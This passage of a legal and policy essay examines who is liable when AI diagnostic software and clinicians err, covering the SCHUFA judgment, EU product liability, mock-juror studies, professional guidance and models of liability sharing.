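Under European data protection law, producing a score can itself count as making a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this article to SCHUFA, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). A bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

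According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also worried that if only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank generally couldn't give one.

The bank's employees may well have had the authority to lend to people with low scores. That would largely satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but it was not decisive under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the Court looked at what banks did with the scores. The judgment therefore comes closer than the AI Act to a test of causal independence. It does not support the idea of a hybrid decision-maker, however, because the Court found that the agency had also made a decision, rather than treating the bank and the agency as one unit.

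The judgment was not about medicine, and its reasoning applies there only partly. A hospital that runs its own software is already answerable to the patient, so the gap is smaller. Refusing someone treatment is probably significant enough for Article 22, while circling a nodule for a radiologist to examine probably isn't. A closer parallel is a company that sends risk scores to hospitals, which nearly always use them to decide who gets an appointment with a specialist. If Article 22 applied, the company would generally need the patients' explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, since the data concern health.

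A court would also find it harder to tell whether a doctor "draws strongly" on a score, since frequent agreement with the score doesn't prove that she does. The court would have to look at cases in which the program was wrong, or compare her readings with ones made without the program.

### Liability for the product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. The patient normally has to prove the defect and its link to the injury, but a court must presume either one if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

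The AI Act relies on a competent overseer, but under this directive the overseer's failure is no defence against the patient. A manufacturer of defective software cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that someone else, such as a radiologist who should have caught the mistake, contributed to the harm. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from others.

Manufacturers won't have to pay for every cancer their programs miss. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a program that misses one cancer in ten may not be defective if its maker openly warned of this. But courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. A patient could argue that, given the many experiments on automation bias, manufacturers should expect hurried clinicians to accept wrong scores, and that a program isn't safe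 enough if it depends on somebody carefully checking every result.

The directive does not cover a doctor's or hospital's own negligence. The European Commission proposed separate rules for claims based on fault in the use of AI but withdrew them in 2025, so such claims still depend on national law.

### Following or rejecting the advice

In a malpractice case, the patient usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this harmed the patient. If a radiologist read a scan with an algorithm's score, the court needs to know what another radiologist could have seen in the scan, but not what the first would have concluded without the score.

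In "Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence" (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered how American law would treat doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice. Suppose a program recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If the doctor follows the advice and the patient is harmed, she may be liable for departing from standard care. If she gives the usual dose instead, she is probably safe from liability, even if the higher dose would have saved him. They concluded that doctors are safest when they use AI to confirm what they were going to do anyway. The law would then encourage doctors to keep their judgement causally independent of the program, even when its advice could have helped the patient.

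Mock jurors are less hostile to AI than this suggests. In "When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?" (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI program's advice and the patient was harmed. When the program had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she accepted the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly improve their judgement of her. Participants seem to have treated both usual practice and the program's advice as evidence of what was reasonable.

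Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested diagnoses in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether he had failed in his duty of care. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the information about the AI changed. The percentages who sided with the patient were:

| What participants were told about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
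|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| It also missed the abnormality, and how often it misses one | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| It found the abnormality, and how often its alarms are false | 48.8 | 73.1 |

If a program found the bleed, that is some evidence that a competent person could have seen it, so the participants had some reason to blame the radiologist. But a program that marks many healthy scans will also mark some bleeds that most radiologists would miss. When participants knew about the false alarms, far fewer blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed. The difference for lung cancer was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

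The radiologist who missed the nodule is in the second row, because her software gave it a low score. She could expect little protection from that score, since the differences between the first two rows could also be due to chance. She has much more reason to fear overruling an alarm. If radiologists expect juries to behave like this, they may order follow-up scans even when they disagree with the program, and more patients will have needless tests.

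These experiments measure first reactions, because the participants read short scenarios and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate as a jury. Many countries also don't use juries in such cases. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what might worry American doctors than of how many would lose in court.

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 calling for legal protection for doctors who decide against using an AI tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such protection would make it easier for a radiologist to trust her own reading. But if it also covered a radiologist who dismissed a well-founded alarm without looking at the scan, it would remove a good reason to look. A better law would protect doctors who had considered the advice and could explain why they rejected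 it.

American law also relies on the doctor's independence in setting manufacturers' duties to patients. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The doctrine assumes that the doctor will weigh the warning against the patient's circumstances. If no doctor judged independently of her tools, this defence would lose its justification.

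### What professional bodies tell doctors

Professional bodies mostly rely on independence of agency. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors in the United States, advised in 2024 that a physician who uses AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. She should be ready to give a rationale for following a recommendation and should document her reasons for departing from one. Simply doing what the program recommended may fall short of the standard of care, even if the patient does well. Australia's regulator, Ahpra, similarly tells practitioners that they remain responsible for safe care and must apply their own judgement to anything an AI produces.

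Asking a doctor for her reasons is sensible both when she agrees with the program and when she disagrees. If she has to write them down only when she disagrees, agreeing takes less work. A hospital that wanted to know whether its doctors were checking the program would ask for reasons in a sample of both kinds of case.

In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* adds that the tools must work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician. Rules like these assign the decision to the physician, but they can't establish that she has the time or knowledge to make it well.

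The American guidance may soon change. KFF reports that the federation convened a group in October 2026 to develop recommendations for medical boards on clinical AI. KFF also stresses that such professional guidance is voluntary, unlike state law.

### The case for one answerable clinician

Patients benefit when one clinician answers for a decision. A patient who wants to know why nobody followed up his nodule can ask the radiologist, without finding out which company trained the software and which committee chose the threshold. The radiologist also has a clear incentive to be careful, because she can't assume somebody else will catch her mistakes. And a medical board can discipline her, but it has no power over a program or, usually, its manufacturer.

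Omeljančiuk and colleagues defend a version of this view on moral grounds, arguing that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool that is incapable of ethical judgement. But they say her control depends on five conditions: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces her to automate a decision, she can trace and explain the system's output, patients know it is being used, and she keeps her authority. They also admit that responsibility becomes unclear when clinicians rely on algorithms they can't verify. Their argument therefore supports holding a clinician answerable where a hospital meets these conditions, but less so where it doesn't.

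Patients can also get these benefits without the clinician bearing all the costs. In the English National Health Service, a doctor can explain a mistake to the patient while the hospital trust pays the compensation for the doctor's negligence. A hospital could likewise name one clinician whom the patient can ask, while the hospital or the manufacturer pays for errors the clinician could not have prevented.

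In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green objects to relying on individual overseers at all. He examined 41 policies that provide for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they make faulty algorithms seem safe and let agencies and vendors blame the overseer. He wants an agency to justify using the algorithm in the first place, and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and reject that justification before the agency adopts the algorithm.

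Clinicians are less helpless than Green's argument might suggest. The lung radiologists at Urbanside investigated unexpected marks and rejected some, and very experienced readers of brain scans resisted false alarms. But they did so under particular conditions, which supports Green's demand for evidence. The radiologist's hospital could test how many of the program's misses she catches at her usual speed before relying on her as a safeguard. If she caught 40 in 100, the hospital would know that her signature makes much less difference than the law assumes.

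Van Voorst's narrower proposal is that clinicians should not be made to oversee systems they can't understand. This fits Article 26 better than one might expect, because a hospital that must assign oversight to competent people should not assign it to a doctor who has no way of doing it.

However, a clinician may be able to check a result without understanding the system behind it, as the lung radiologists did. Excluding clinicians from oversight because they don't understand a program would lose these useful checks. Van Voorst's argument is stronger when clinicians can't check the result, as the staff in Estonia largely couldn't. In such cases the hospital needs someone to test the program on patients whose diagnoses are certain and to withdraw it if it fails. The doctor would still be responsible for how she treats the patient, but not for certifying the program's result.

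### Sharing the liability

Doctors' organisations have recently proposed dividing liability instead of leaving most of it with the clinician. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, under which a customer agrees to cover a vendor's losses. Without limits on these clauses, a hospital that had gained the right to hold the manufacturer liable could sign that right away when buying the program.

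The AMA has a separate framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. It would assign accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Philosophers use much the same conditions to assign blame, so the framework could excuse a radiologist whom nobody had warned about a weakness in the AI and still hold a careless one liable. The framework is not binding, and parties to a dispute would often disagree about who had known what.

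Some proposals would make manufacturers more responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the makers are best able to evaluate them. The AMA's November policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable, rather than the physician, when a defective product harms a patient. Doctors have an obvious interest in these proposals, but the argument that makers are best able to evaluate their devices is a good one for faults that only the maker could have found. It is weaker for a fault that appears only with a particular hospital's scanner, because the hospital is better placed to detect it.

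How liability is divided may also affect whether a doctor uses her own judgement. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a company whose doctors can either confirm an AI's diagnosis in five minutes or make their own in ten. The doctor bears a share θ of the loss L from each error. She confirms the AI's diagnosis if the effort this saves her is worth at least as much as her extra expected liability:

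effort saved ≥ θ × L × (her own accuracy − accuracy when she confirms the AI).

In Xiao's example, a clinician who confirms the algorithm's answer instead of making her own diagnosis saves effort worth 60, but she is right 90 per cent of the time instead of 95. An error costs 2,000, and she bears a share θ of that cost. Confirming therefore adds 100θ to her expected liability, so she makes her own diagnosis only if her share is more than 0.60. If an error costs 4,000, a share above 0.30 is enough.

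But the company does best by setting her share at 0.40 and letting her confirm. Confirming saves her effort worth 60 per patient, while the additional errors cost 100, so she would be right to diagnose independently if she bore the whole loss. Xiao assumes that doctors become increasingly costly to recruit and manage as their liability rises, so the company stops at 0.40. It also employs five doctors for 50 patients an hour. If they all diagnosed independently, they could see only 30, and the company would need at least nine doctors. A higher share of the liability would give them a reason to diagnose independently, but the company would also have to give them enough time to do so.

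These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption that doctors are less accurate when they use the AI. If confirming its diagnosis were at least as accurate as working alone, no share of the liability would persuade Xiao's doctors to do the extra work. The model also leaves out the doctor who reaches her own diagnosis and then consults the program. It assumes that a doctor pays in proportion to the errors, but the mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct alarm than on one who had made the same mistake alone.

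A compensation fund would avoid some of these disputes. New Zealand's public scheme pays people for many injuries caused by treatment without requiring them to prove fault. Under such a scheme, the patient with the missed cancer would not have to show whether the radiologist or the software was more to blame, though he might still have to show that the delay harmed him. But the hospital and the manufacturer would have little reason to prevent the next error unless the fund charged them more when patients were injured. To set those charges fairly, the fund would still have to find out which of them could have prevented the injury.
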